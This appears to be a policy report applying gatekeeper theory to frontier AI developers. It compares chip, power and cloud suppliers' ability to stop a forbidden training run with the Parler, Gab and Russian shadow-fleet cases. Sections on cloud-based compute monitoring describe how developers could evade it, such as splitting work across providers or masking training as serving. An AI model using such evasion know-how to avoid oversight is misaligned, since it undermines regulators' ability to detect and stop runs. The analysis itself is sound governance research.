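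The refusal changed Parler as well as delaying it. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* reports that the board fired the chief executive while the site was down, and that Parler relaunched with new guidelines and a promise to remove content that incited violence. The company announced that it no longer depended on "so-called 'Big Tech'", according to MediaPost's *Social Platform Parler Returns Online*. But most people use a social network on their phones, and SkySilk could not return the app to Apple's store. Apple let it back in in the spring of 2021, after Parler had agreed to moderate the iPhone version more strictly. Apple had more control than Amazon, which could only interrupt the service because other companies also rent out servers, whereas iPhone owners had no other practical way to install the app.

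Gab, a rival with even looser rules, had gone through this earlier. Microsoft's cloud business ended its contract with Gab in 2018, and the Columbia Journalism Review lists the hosting company Joyent and the payment companies PayPal and Stripe among the others that rejected it. That October, a man who had posted antisemitic messages on Gab killed eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. GoDaddy, which registered Gab's web address, then told it to move to another registrar. Gab was offline for about a week, until Epik, a smaller registrar, accepted it. Epik's founder considered Gab a victim of "digital censorship" (Fortune, 2018).

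Gab moved onto its own servers after these refusals, so it had no Amazon account to lose when Amazon dropped Parler in 2021. Religion News Service reported that Gab later expanded its data centre to, in its founder's words, "preserve a parallel Christian society on the internet". But a website also needs a registrar to connect its name to its servers, and in January 2021 Gab was still a customer of the registrar Epik, according to Fortune (2021). If Epik had dropped Gab, Gab would have had to find another willing registrar or ask its users to follow it to a new address.

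Parler saved the expense of running its own servers until January 2021, then lost a month of business just when it was most in the news. Gab had to buy and maintain equipment every year, whether or not anyone threatened it. Owning servers protected Gab from hosting companies but did not bring back the payment companies or the app stores.

An AI developer could not replace its cloud provider as easily as Parler did. Hundreds of companies rent out the ordinary servers that a social network runs on, but a small provider like SkySilk could not supply the accelerators for a frontier training run, even if its owner wanted to help. The comparison is closer for a finished model, which can serve a modest number of users on far fewer chips. Amazon could also read Parler's public posts before deciding, whereas a cloud company has no comparable way to see what a training run is for.

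### The oil price cap and the shadow fleet

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia banned their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude oil bound for other countries unless it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Caps on refined products followed in February 2023. The governments wanted Russia to earn less from its oil but keep exporting it, because a sudden shortage would have raised prices everywhere.

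The plan relied on the West's strong position in shipping. A group of mutual insurers, most of them based in Western countries, covers about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage against claims such as oil spills, and Greek companies own many of the tankers. If these businesses refused any cargo priced above the cap, Russia would have to accept the lower price or find other ships and insurance.

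Insurers were what Kraakman calls bouncers, but an insurer seldom sees what a buyer pays for a cargo. The rules therefore let insurers rely on signed statements from their customers that the price was within the cap. This kept the checks simple, but a customer could get insurance for a cargo sold above the cap by signing a false statement.

Russia and the traders who worked with it mostly did without these gatekeepers. They bought old tankers through companies whose real owners were hard to trace, registered them in countries willing to accept them, and insured them in Russia or with little-known firms. The ships, which people in the industry call the shadow fleet, included some that had already carried Iranian or Venezuelan oil under earlier sanctions.

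The research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics estimated in October 2024 that such tankers were carrying 4.1 million barrels of Russian oil a day by June of that year, up from 2.4 million a year earlier. That was about 70 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil exports. The institute estimated that assembling the fleet cost around $10 billion.

If each of those 4.1 million barrels a day sold for $10 more than the cap allowed, a margin chosen only for illustration, the extra income would be about $15 billion a year. That would cover the ships' purchase price in eight months, not counting running costs. When Russian crude fell below $60 in the spring of 2025, some Western tankers returned to the trade because they could then carry it legally.

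The replacement was worse, but its flaws mattered more to others than to Russia. Many of the tankers were over fifteen years old, and coastal states could not be sure the insurers would pay for a large spill. In January 2025 the *Eventin*, carrying about 99,000 tonnes of oil, lost power and drifted off the German coast until tugs secured it. If it had broken up, Germany would have had to deal with the damage before looking for someone to pay.

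Western governments then shifted their focus from the services to the ships. The United States began sanctioning individual tankers in October 2023, and most of those it named in the first months stopped loading Russian oil for long periods. On 10 January 2025 it sanctioned more than 180 vessels, along with two of Russia's main maritime insurers. A large port operator in China's Shandong province had just barred tankers under American sanctions, and India said it would turn away newly sanctioned ships. Neither the operator nor India objected to Russian oil itself, but the companies using their ports needed access to dollars and American banks.

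The listings raised Russia's costs without stopping its exports. Unlisted tankers took over many of the cargoes, and some listed ships eventually returned to service. The European Union had put more than 550 vessels on its own list by October 2025, but a European listing generally did less to deter Asian buyers than an American one. Listing ships works best when governments list them faster than the other side can buy replacements.

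Russia is a poor model for an AI company in two respects. It is a state outside the jurisdiction of the governments that set the cap, while Google has its headquarters, its managers and most of its property within reach of American courts. Tankers are also much easier to replace than AI accelerators. Many owners will sell to buyers they don't know, and a twenty-year-old tanker can still carry oil, while twenty-year-old chips would be useless for training a frontier model.

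### How long a replacement takes and who pays for a bad one

| Case | Time to get past the gatekeeper | What got worse | Outsiders still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | About three years on the 737 MAX, under a scheme that dated from 2005 | The FAA's knowledge of the aircraft | Foreign regulators |
| Parler | Just over a month | Lost posts and no mobile app | A new host and the app stores |
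| Gab | About a week in 2018, none in 2021 | Fewer ways to take payments | A domain registrar |
| Russian oil | About 18 months to reach 70 per cent of exports | Older ships and doubtful insurance | Ports, buyers and flag states |

The length of the delay depended largely on what was already available when the gatekeeper refused. Parler and Gab rented or bought standard equipment. Russia could buy second-hand tankers, and it had months of warning because the G7 announced its plan well before the cap took effect. An AI developer would find no comparable stock of idle accelerators, so a sudden refusal should delay it longer than it delayed Parler.

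A poor replacement deters a company only if the company suffers from it. Parler's owners lost users and income while the site was down, which gave them a reason to compromise. The owners of an old, badly insured tanker can leave much of the cost of a spill to people on the nearest coast. Boeing did suffer from the MAX, but only after years in which lighter scrutiny had saved it time and money. An AI developer with a slow or unreliable data centre suffers at once, as Parler did during its month offline. A careless safety test is more like bad insurance on a tanker, because the people harmed by a dangerous model may have no connection with the developer. Poor quality therefore does less to deter a developer from replacing an outside evaluator than from replacing a cloud company.

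Getting past one gatekeeper also left each of them dependent on others, some of which were more likely to refuse. Gab picked Epik because Epik was willing to serve it, and shipowners picked flag registries and insurers that asked few questions. A supplier chosen for its willingness to cooperate is unlikely to block a customer, even one that could not survive without it. Apple, the European aviation regulator and the American banking system had more influence because nobody had chosen them for their leniency and they were hard to replace. A developer with its own chips and data centres may still need outsiders like these, and they are more likely to stop it than any supplier it has picked for itself.

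## What does Google own, and what must it still buy?

Google comes closer than any other AI developer to supplying itself. In its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, describes a "full-stack approach" that covers data centres, chips, research and the products people use. The filing also warns that only a few qualified suppliers can provide the company's specialised AI chips, and that a lack of capacity would limit its ability to train models.

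### From the model to the phone

Google owns its main AI models, the Gemini family, outright and employs people to test them. Google DeepMind develops the models. Google formed this unit in 2023 by merging its research group Google Brain with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. It released the first Gemini that December.

Google develops its TPU chips with other companies. It has used TPUs in its data centres since 2015, and for about ten years its only development partner was Broadcom, an American chip company. The Taiwanese company MediaTek joined the programme in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. Google announced the eighth generation in April 2026. It developed the training chip, TPU 8t, with Broadcom, and the chip for running finished models, TPU 8i, with MediaTek, according to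 bin.ua's *Google показала TPU восьмого покоління з різким стрибком ефективності та обсягу памʼяті* (2026).

Google also buys Nvidia's GPUs. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them a core part of its range of accelerators in Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). Google buys them partly because cloud customers expect them to be available, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*. Google trained Gemini 3.1 Pro on TPUs, according to bin.ua, so it can train a leading model without Nvidia's chips.

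Google has built its own data centres since 2006, but demand for computing has outpaced construction. Alphabet disclosed "significant leasing arrangements" with outside operators. On a July 2026 call, its managers described outside capacity as a costly way to serve large customers until Google's own was ready. SpaceX came up as an example, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Alphabet has also guaranteed some third parties' data-centre and power projects, according to its quarterly report, *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026). If SpaceX or another landlord ended its contract, Google would lose that capacity but keep running its own data centres.

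If Google needs more computing capacity, it could use the machines it now rents to cloud customers. Pichai said in July 2026 that Google's first priority in allocating computing was what it needed to compete at the frontier (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). Customer contracts limit how quickly Google could take capacity back, but new and expiring contracts give it some room.

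Google also controls most of the ways Gemini reaches the public. It has run Search since 1998 and released the Chrome browser and the Android operating system in 2008. Alphabet counted fifteen products that used Gemini models and had at least half a billion users each, including seven with two billion. The separate Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by October 2026, according to Exame's *Dona do Google amplia queima de caixa* (2026). Apple could remove that app from iPhones, as it removed Parler's, but Google would still have Android and the web.

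### Who makes a TPU

Google decides how a TPU should work but does not manufacture chips. Broadcom or MediaTek helps turn the plan into a detailed layout and arrange production, and TSMC makes the processor. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a common base. TSMC's most advanced production lines depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells.

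Google has been making Broadcom easier to replace. It brought in MediaTek, then signed an agreement in August 2026 with a third designer, the American company Marvell. Hart (2026), in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon*, reports that the deal covers custom chips for TPU systems and comes with a share warrant worth up to $12.2 billion. But if Broadcom quit halfway through a chip generation, MediaTek could not simply take over its work. Google calls designing a new chip a "multi-year process" in a blog post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Challenges Nvidia With Two New Specialised TPU Systems* (2026). A fair guess is that a new training chip from another partner would take two or three years, and until then Google would have to buy more GPUs from Nvidia.

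Broadcom has little reason to refuse to supply Google. It told investors in April 2026 that it had signed a long-term agreement to develop and supply future TPUs. Under a second agreement, it will supply networking and other parts for Google's racks until as late as 2031. Anthropic also plans to draw about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom from 2027. A refusal would put all of this business at risk, and Google could probably sue. MediaTek, which earns most of its money from phones, could survive the loss of Google more easily, but it has only just won the work.

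TSMC is harder to replace and would lose less if Google left. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but they can't manufacture a layout designed for TSMC's process. Engineers would have to redo and retest much of the physical design, and the new foundry would need spare capacity for both manufacturing and packaging. Switching would probably take at least two years. TSMC has other customers waiting, and Nvidia, Apple and AMD could take up much of the capacity Google left.

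TSMC would find it hard to deny Google chips, even though it looks like a strong gatekeeper, because it also makes Nvidia's GPUs. If TSMC stopped making TPUs, Google could buy more of those GPUs instead. To cut Google off completely, TSMC would have to persuade Nvidia and AMD to stop selling to one of their biggest customers.

ASML has this problem in a more extreme form. EUV machines took about two decades to develop and no competitor sells one, so nobody could replace ASML within the life of any current AI project. But ASML sells its machines to TSMC, not Google, and TSMC makes TPUs, GPUs and iPhone processors on the same production lines. ASML could hurt Google only by refusing to sell or service machines for TSMC, which would eventually cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips.

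The memory makers can target a refusal more precisely because they know roughly which accelerator each order is for, but there are three of them. According to Tom's Hardware, Google's eighth-generation TPUs use HBM3E, an older type of memory than the HBM4 in Nvidia's newest chips. All three companies make HBM3E. If one refused, Google could turn to the other two, but it might wait a year or more because memory makers sell much of their output in advance and a new supplier's parts need testing. If all three refused, Google would have no substitute for years. But competitors who agree to boycott a customer risk an antitrust case unless a law requires the boycott. Like TSMC, the memory makers would lose little by refusing Google while memory is scarce.

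### What a chip supplier can see

Kraakman's fourth condition was that the gatekeeper can detect misconduct at reasonable cost, which chip suppliers are poorly placed to do. TSMC receives the complete layout of a chip. Its engineers can count the transistors, see the connections for fast memory and conclude that the chip is an AI accelerator. But they cannot tell what Google will run on it, because the same TPU can answer search queries or train a forbidden model.

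Broadcom knows somewhat more, because it supplies networking as well as chips. A network that joins tens of thousands of processors is a sign that the buyer intends to train large models. But Google trains them openly, and Broadcom can't tell from the network whether a particular run breaks a rule. Memory makers see how many stacks Google's partners order, and ASML sees only TSMC's demand for machines.

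None of these companies needs access to Google's data centres to do its job, and most of their work is finished months before training begins. A supplier would normally learn of a forbidden project from a journalist, a regulator or a whistleblower. It can still refuse to sell to buyers on a list, but someone else has to decide who belongs on it.

### The refusals that governments ordered

So far governments have written it through export controls, laws that bar companies from sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers without a licence.

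The best test is TSMC's treatment of Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment and one of its largest customers. In May 2020 the United States extended its controls to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei and stopped shipments that September, and Huawei stockpiled chips in the months between. Even with strong state support, Huawei took about three years to replace TSMC. In 2023 it launched a phone with a processor from SMIC, a Chinese foundry, made on a process several years behind TSMC's best.

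A second case shows how little TSMC knew about where its chips ended up. In October 2024 it suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after analysts took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found a TSMC-made chip inside. TSMC acted before any government order named Sophgo, but the refusal was not entirely voluntary, because the law already banned supplying Huawei and TSMC risked a penalty. By then it had made a large number of the chips, relying on what Sophgo had told it.

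The American government then gave foundries more to check. A rule published in January 2025 tells them to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless an approved company vouches for it or a trusted packaging firm confirms that it has too few transistors. The rule suits the information a foundry has, but it doesn't cover what customers do with the chips, since that doesn't change the number of transistors.

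ASML and the memory makers have also followed government orders. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory there in December 2024. The closest any of these companies has come to refusing on its own may be Samsung's decision in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, to suspend all shipments to Russia, including phones. Samsung stopped supplying a whole country at war, so it did not have to judge what any one customer was doing. There is no well-known case of TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, MediaTek or a memory maker turning away a developer because of how it trained its models.

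Export controls are most useful against a company that a government cannot regulate directly. The United States could not order Huawei to stop building AI accelerators, so it restricted what Huawei's suppliers could sell to the company. Google is subject to American courts, so a regulator with the legal power to stop a training run could order Google directly. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in principle use their own export controls against Google, but all three rely on the United States for trade or defence and are unlikely to risk a dispute with it over one company's training run.

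### A refusal reaches only the next chips

If TSMC and every other chip company refused to supply Google, its installed TPUs would keep working, because they need no contact with the factory that made them. They also stay useful for years. ServerNews' *Google вынуждена отказывать клиентам из-за нехватки ИИ-ускорителей* (2025) reports that Amin Vahdat, a Google vice-president, said in autumn 2025 that TPUs seven or eight years old were running at full capacity. But a few chips fail each year, so without spares the fleet would slowly shrink.

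An example with invented numbers illustrates how much computing Google would lose because of the refusal. Google begins the year with 100 units of computing, where a unit is a fixed number of chips, and steady deliveries would double that to 200 by the end of the year. If deliveries stop on the first day, Google ends the year with half the fleet it planned. Over the year, it loses a third of its planned computing, because its fleet would have averaged 150 units instead of 100.

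Suppose Google had also reserved a quarter of its fleet for a forbidden training run that needs 25 units for a year. The run takes twelve months on the frozen fleet, but would have taken just under nine on the growing fleet, because the reserved quarter would have grown too. If each month of delay costs $1 billion, as in the earlier model, the refusal costs Google a little over $3 billion. The project is worth $10 billion, so Google goes ahead.

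Google can even keep to the original date by raising the run's share from 25 units to about 34, which leaves 66 for everything else instead of 75. The refusal was meant to stop the training run, but it would instead leave less for cloud customers and Google's other products.

Deliveries would probably not stop so suddenly either, since a chip takes months to manufacture and package. If TSMC finished the chips it had started and deliveries continued for four more months, the fleet would level off at 133 units.

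The effect grows over time. If Google had planned to double its fleet again in the second year, it would end that year with a quarter of the computing it expected. A run that needed 200 units for a year would occupy the whole frozen fleet for two years, leaving nothing for Search or customers. Better software would get more work out of the old chips, but competitors could use better software on new ones. A foundry's refusal could therefore hold back the models Google hopes to train in two or three years. To stop a particular run, the foundry would have to refuse before it delivered the chips, when the run may still be only a plan.

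### Electricity

Unlike chips, power must be supplied to a data centre continuously. Cutting it off stops installed chips as well as new ones, whereas a chip supplier can only withhold new ones.

Power companies are poorly placed to judge how a customer uses electricity. A utility can measure how much a site draws and when, including the sharp swings that large training runs can cause, but it can't learn anything about the model from its meters. American utilities also generally have a legal duty to serve the customers in their area on equal terms, so a utility could not easily disconnect Google for running an experiment the utility disapproved of, and it would lose a very large customer if it did. Utilities do disconnect customers who don't pay or who endanger the grid, but there is no well-known case of one cutting off an AI developer over its models.

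Texas has gone further than most places in allowing disconnection for public safety. A 2025 law lets the grid operator cut power to large data centres in an emergency. O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom* traces the law to a 2021 winter storm, when more than 200 people died and millions lost their heating while industrial sites stayed online. Such a cut would typically last hours or days, and many data centres have backup generators to keep them running.

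A new site is more exposed than one already operating, because it may wait years for a grid connection. Alphabet told investors that the availability of power, water and land increasingly limits how fast it can expand, and that securing energy involves "complex, long-lead-time arrangements".

A developer can get around the grid by generating its own electricity. When xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis in 2024, it relied on mobile gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power. Google's parent, Alphabet, moved toward this approach in December 2025, when it agreed to buy Intersect, which develops power plants alongside data centres, for $4.75 billion. Generating power this way at full scale takes time, because manufacturers of the largest turbines have orders stretching years ahead, and a gas plant needs fuel and an air-pollution permit. The developer therefore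 depends on turbine manufacturers, fuel suppliers and, again, a government instead of the utility.

Google can also get around a gatekeeper by building elsewhere. In one quarter of 2025, its announced plans included $15 billion for the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, $5.8 billion for Belgium and $9 billion each for South Carolina, Oklahoma and Virginia, according to ServerNews. No single utility or state could block all of these projects.

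### The Texas pause of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Texas used its control over grid connections to hold up new data centres. On 3 August its governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, and halted approvals until it was complete. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were seeking connections. ERCOT had requests for 474 gigawatts, about nine-tenths of it for data centres, on a grid whose record demand was 91 gigawatts.

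Much of that demand was never likely to appear, as the chair of the state's utility commission had said in June (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Developers also often apply in several places for a single project. The pause therefore delayed many fewer data centres than the queue suggests.

National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that the audit covered power and water use, tax breaks, noise, traffic and ownership. It did not cover what the computers would be used for, so a reckless training plan would not have counted against a developer.

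The order also appeared to leave out sites that generated all their own power and never connected to ERCOT's grid, and sites in the roughly fifty Texas counties outside ERCOT's area. Lawyers noticed this within a day, and Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider alternatives to ERCOT's process. As with Coase's sales tax, firms that could supply themselves had the advantage, since a company that could afford to build a power plant could go ahead while smaller ones waited.

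On 21 September Abbott closed much of the gap. He told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data-centre projects and said no state agency should grant approvals until the audit was done, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). A gas-fired plant needs an air permit whether or not it connects to the grid, so the order also affected self-powered sites.

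The agency applied the halt unevenly. Within days it mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects meant for data centres, according to a report by two campaign groups that Kern cites, although the governor's office said it had approved no permits. In October the groups found that some construction permits were still going through. The agency said it had suspended them, and it shut down its electronic filing system so that staff would review applications on paper, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

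Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November. The agency returned to normal reviews on 16 November, eight weeks after the halt began. ERCOT had not yet finished its grid audit and planned to report on 10 December. The first permit after the halt appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site, according to a Politico report that Kern cites. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January, campaigned on keeping approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

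A state government can evidently delay new data centres, including those of the richest companies, without affecting the ones already running. A pause of a few months in Texas is an inconvenience for Google, which has sites in other states and abroad. A national government that made the same permits depend on how a developer behaved would be much harder to avoid.

### How the other large developers compare

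In 2021 Google was the only large AI company with its own chips, data centres and models, but Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had closed much of the gap by mid-2026, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Amazon has a chip called Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA. SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes the Grok models, relies mainly on Nvidia's chips. None of these companies manufactures its own accelerators, and TSMC makes nearly all the ones they use.

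Meta now gets some of its chips from Google. According to The Decoder, Meta signed a contract in February 2026 to rent TPUs and was considering buying them for its own data centres. That spring, Google made its first TPU deliveries to customers' data centres but did not name the customers. By October, TPUs were running in Meta's data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*). *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Meta was also close to a five-year lease on about 375 megawatts of TPUs from Crux AI, a joint venture between Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone.

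Google has more influence over Meta when it rents out chips than when it sells them. If the two companies fell out, Google could refuse to renew a cloud contract, and might press Crux to do the same. It could not easily switch off a TPU that Meta owned and kept in its own building, although it could withhold spare parts and software updates. Meta also has other suppliers. In the same month as the rental contract, it agreed to buy Nvidia's current and future AI chips, and AMD said it would sell Meta up to $60 billion worth of its own, according to Republic World's *Meta Signs Multi-Billion-Dollar Deal To Rent Google AI Chips*.

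| Developer | Models | AI chips | Data centres | Routes to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owned | Own TPUs, with shared design; Nvidia's bought | Mostly owned, some rented | Owned: Search, Android, Chrome |
| Meta | Owned | Own MTIA; Nvidia's, AMD's and Google's bought; more of Google's rented | Owned, plus rented cloud capacity | Owned: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| SpaceXAI | Owned | Bought, mainly from Nvidia | Owned, with some capacity let to others | Owned: X |
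| Microsoft | Owned, plus OpenAI's under licence | Own Maia; Nvidia's bought | Owned, some rented | Owned: Windows, Office |
| Amazon | Owned, plus Anthropic's for resale | Own Trainium; Nvidia's bought | Mostly owned, some rented | Owned: its cloud, Alexa |

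## Can a cloud company refuse a developer that rents from it?

Anthropic competes with Google but rents much of its computing from it, and gets most of the rest from other large companies. In principle, any of them could stop serving Anthropic, as Amazon did with Parler. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments should use this leverage by legally requiring compute providers to help enforce AI rules.

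"Governing Through the Cloud" describes four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they would protect models from theft and data centres from attack. As record keepers, they would log how much computing each customer used, so that investigators could trace a model after an accident. As verifiers, they would check who the customer is and some facts about its work, such as whether a training run is large enough that the law requires a report. As enforcers, they would cut off a developer that breaks the rules, or shut down a system that is spreading like a computer worm.

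Only the enforcer is a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense. It still needs information from the record keeper and the verifier, because it cannot refuse a forbidden project it does not know about.

Companies in other industries already screen their customers. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks have to look for laundered money. Heim and colleagues would apply the new duties only to customers whose projects cost tens of millions of dollars or more, so an ordinary business renting a few servers would be unaffected. Several of their examples of enforcement assume that the provider would ask to see a developer's licence, but a government would have to issue licences first, and the United States does not license AI developers.

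### What a provider can tell without reading the code

A provider starts with the bill. It knows who pays, how many accelerators of which type the customer rents, where they are and for how long. That is enough for a rough estimate of the size of a training run:

operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022 and can each perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, a training run on them passes 10²⁶ operations after about 145 days. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models to the government at that threshold. Even a provider that doesn't know the chips' actual speed can calculate from their top speed that the run needs at least 58 days to reach it.

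The next source is the hardware, where providers routinely measure how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data moves between them. During training, thousands of chips work in step, exchange results after every batch and save copies of the weights at intervals. A finished model that answers users' questions usually runs on many small groups of chips that exchange little data with one another, and the load rises and falls with users' activity through the day. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably develop ways to tell these patterns apart without opening the customer's files, but they list evasion as an unsolved problem.

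Reinforcement learning has made it harder for a cloud company to tell training from serving customers. In this method, a model writes many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Writing the attempts takes much of the computing, and from the outside it looks much like serving customers. A developer can also spread its work over several suppliers, each of which sees only part of it. Anthropic has written software that distributes its work across four families of chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. It did this to save money and depend less on any one supplier, but it limits what each supplier can see as much as deliberate concealment would. A government could still work out the total by collecting every provider's records.

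A provider cannot learn what data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide a customer's work even from the machine's owner, may offer a way around this. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, a customer might use it to prove that it had run a certain test without handing over the model.

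For now, a cloud provider could enforce a rule about the size of a training run. It could enforce a rule against releasing a model that deceives its testers only if someone who had tested the model told the provider what they found.

### The customer-identification rule

The proposal built on a rule the American government was already writing. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, because hackers abroad were renting American servers anonymously. President Biden's 2023 order added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained very large models. Commerce published a draft rule covering both in January 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the rule to American customers who used computing on the same scale, then add verification and enforcement.

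Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order survived, but Commerce has apparently issued no final rule under it. Cloud companies must still refuse sanctioned customers, as other American businesses must.

The draft rule would not have covered Anthropic or OpenAI, because both are American companies. Whether a cloud company may refuse either of them therefore depends mainly on their contracts.

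### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic had to describe those contracts before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus for American investors, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times before its shares began trading on 19 November. The minimum it must pay Google rose between versions. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports a figure of $111.1 billion in a September draft that Reuters saw. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports $114.5 billion in October and $121.3 billion in the first amendment, dated 2 November.

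Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, describes the November amendment's terms for the three big cloud companies. Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the computing, and if it spends less than that with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference.

SpaceX, a newer supplier, agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic part of its Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, further agreements had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, also leases chips to Anthropic directly.

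| Supplier | Amount | Period | Disclosed terms for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic may cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not put it right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic may cancel for Microsoft's breach, or give up capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
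| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | May 2026 to 2029 | Either side may leave on 90 days' notice, under the May agreements |
| Broadcom | $125.2bn in lease payments, before interest | Five years | Neither side may cancel except after a default |

The first three rows use the 2 November amendment. The SpaceX and Broadcom amounts come from the October filing, and Broadcom's cancellation terms come from the September draft.

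By early November, Anthropic had signed agreements to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts about $213.8 billion of that, about a quarter, under arrangements that can still be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals with no fixed price.

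### No disclosed clause about how the models behave

Most of the published terms cover when Anthropic may leave, because investors want to know what it will owe. A gatekeeper needs the right to end the agreement itself, and SpaceX has that right. Either party can end the May agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a passage from SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. The passage includes no requirement to give a reason, so SpaceX could leave because it feared what Anthropic was building or because it wanted the chips back.

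None of the disclosed terms lets Google, Amazon, Microsoft or Broadcom withdraw computing because of how Anthropic's models behave, but an undisclosed term might. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 33 exhibits that Anthropic published with its prospectus. They include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, but no cloud-hosting contract, and many passages are blacked out.

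The financing agreements that Rijo describes set commercial conditions. Some of Google's money depends on Anthropic's revenue, and some of Amazon's depends on how much computing capacity is in place. Broadcom lends Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover its chip rent, normally at 9 per cent interest, but at 13 per cent on notes issued during a "Breach Period" under the agreement. So at least one kind of trouble between the two companies makes the chips more expensive for Anthropic without taking them away.

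The cloud companies' standard terms are broader and generally let the provider suspend a customer who breaks the law or attacks other people's computers. Amazon relied on its terms of use when it closed Parler's account. If Anthropic accepted similar terms, Amazon might have grounds to suspend it if one of its models broke into a bank from Amazon's servers. However, a customer that spends $110 billion can negotiate its own contract, and Anthropic is unlikely to have agreed that Amazon could switch it off at will.

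### Could Anthropic carry on without one of them?

Anthropic would have a harder time moving its work than the three-cloud developer in the earlier model, which switched to its other two providers and lost only a month. Anthropic also has several suppliers, and uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. But if one refused it, the remaining suppliers' machines would already be full, because Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more computing than it has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

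It could buy more computing at short notice, but at a higher price. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, about half its computing bill, and said that this "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale in November brought in much more. Money would therefore be less of a problem than finding enough chips.

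Anthropic could also cut other research to make room for a forbidden training run. Serving customers took at most 27 per cent of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and most of the rest went on training and research. Suppose Anthropic has 100 units of computing and a supplier that provides 33 of them withdraws overnight. (The real shares are not public.) If Anthropic keeps using 27 units for customers, it has 40 left for everything else, down from 73. If the forbidden run needs 30 units, it can still go ahead, but only 10 units remain for other research.

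The run might have to move to a different kind of chip, which could take weeks or months even with software built for the move. The refusal would hurt Anthropic more than the chip-supply cut hurt Google in the earlier example, because Google kept every chip it had already installed. Anthropic might respond by accepting a smaller change, such as another round of testing, but it probably would not abandon a project worth many billions of dollars.

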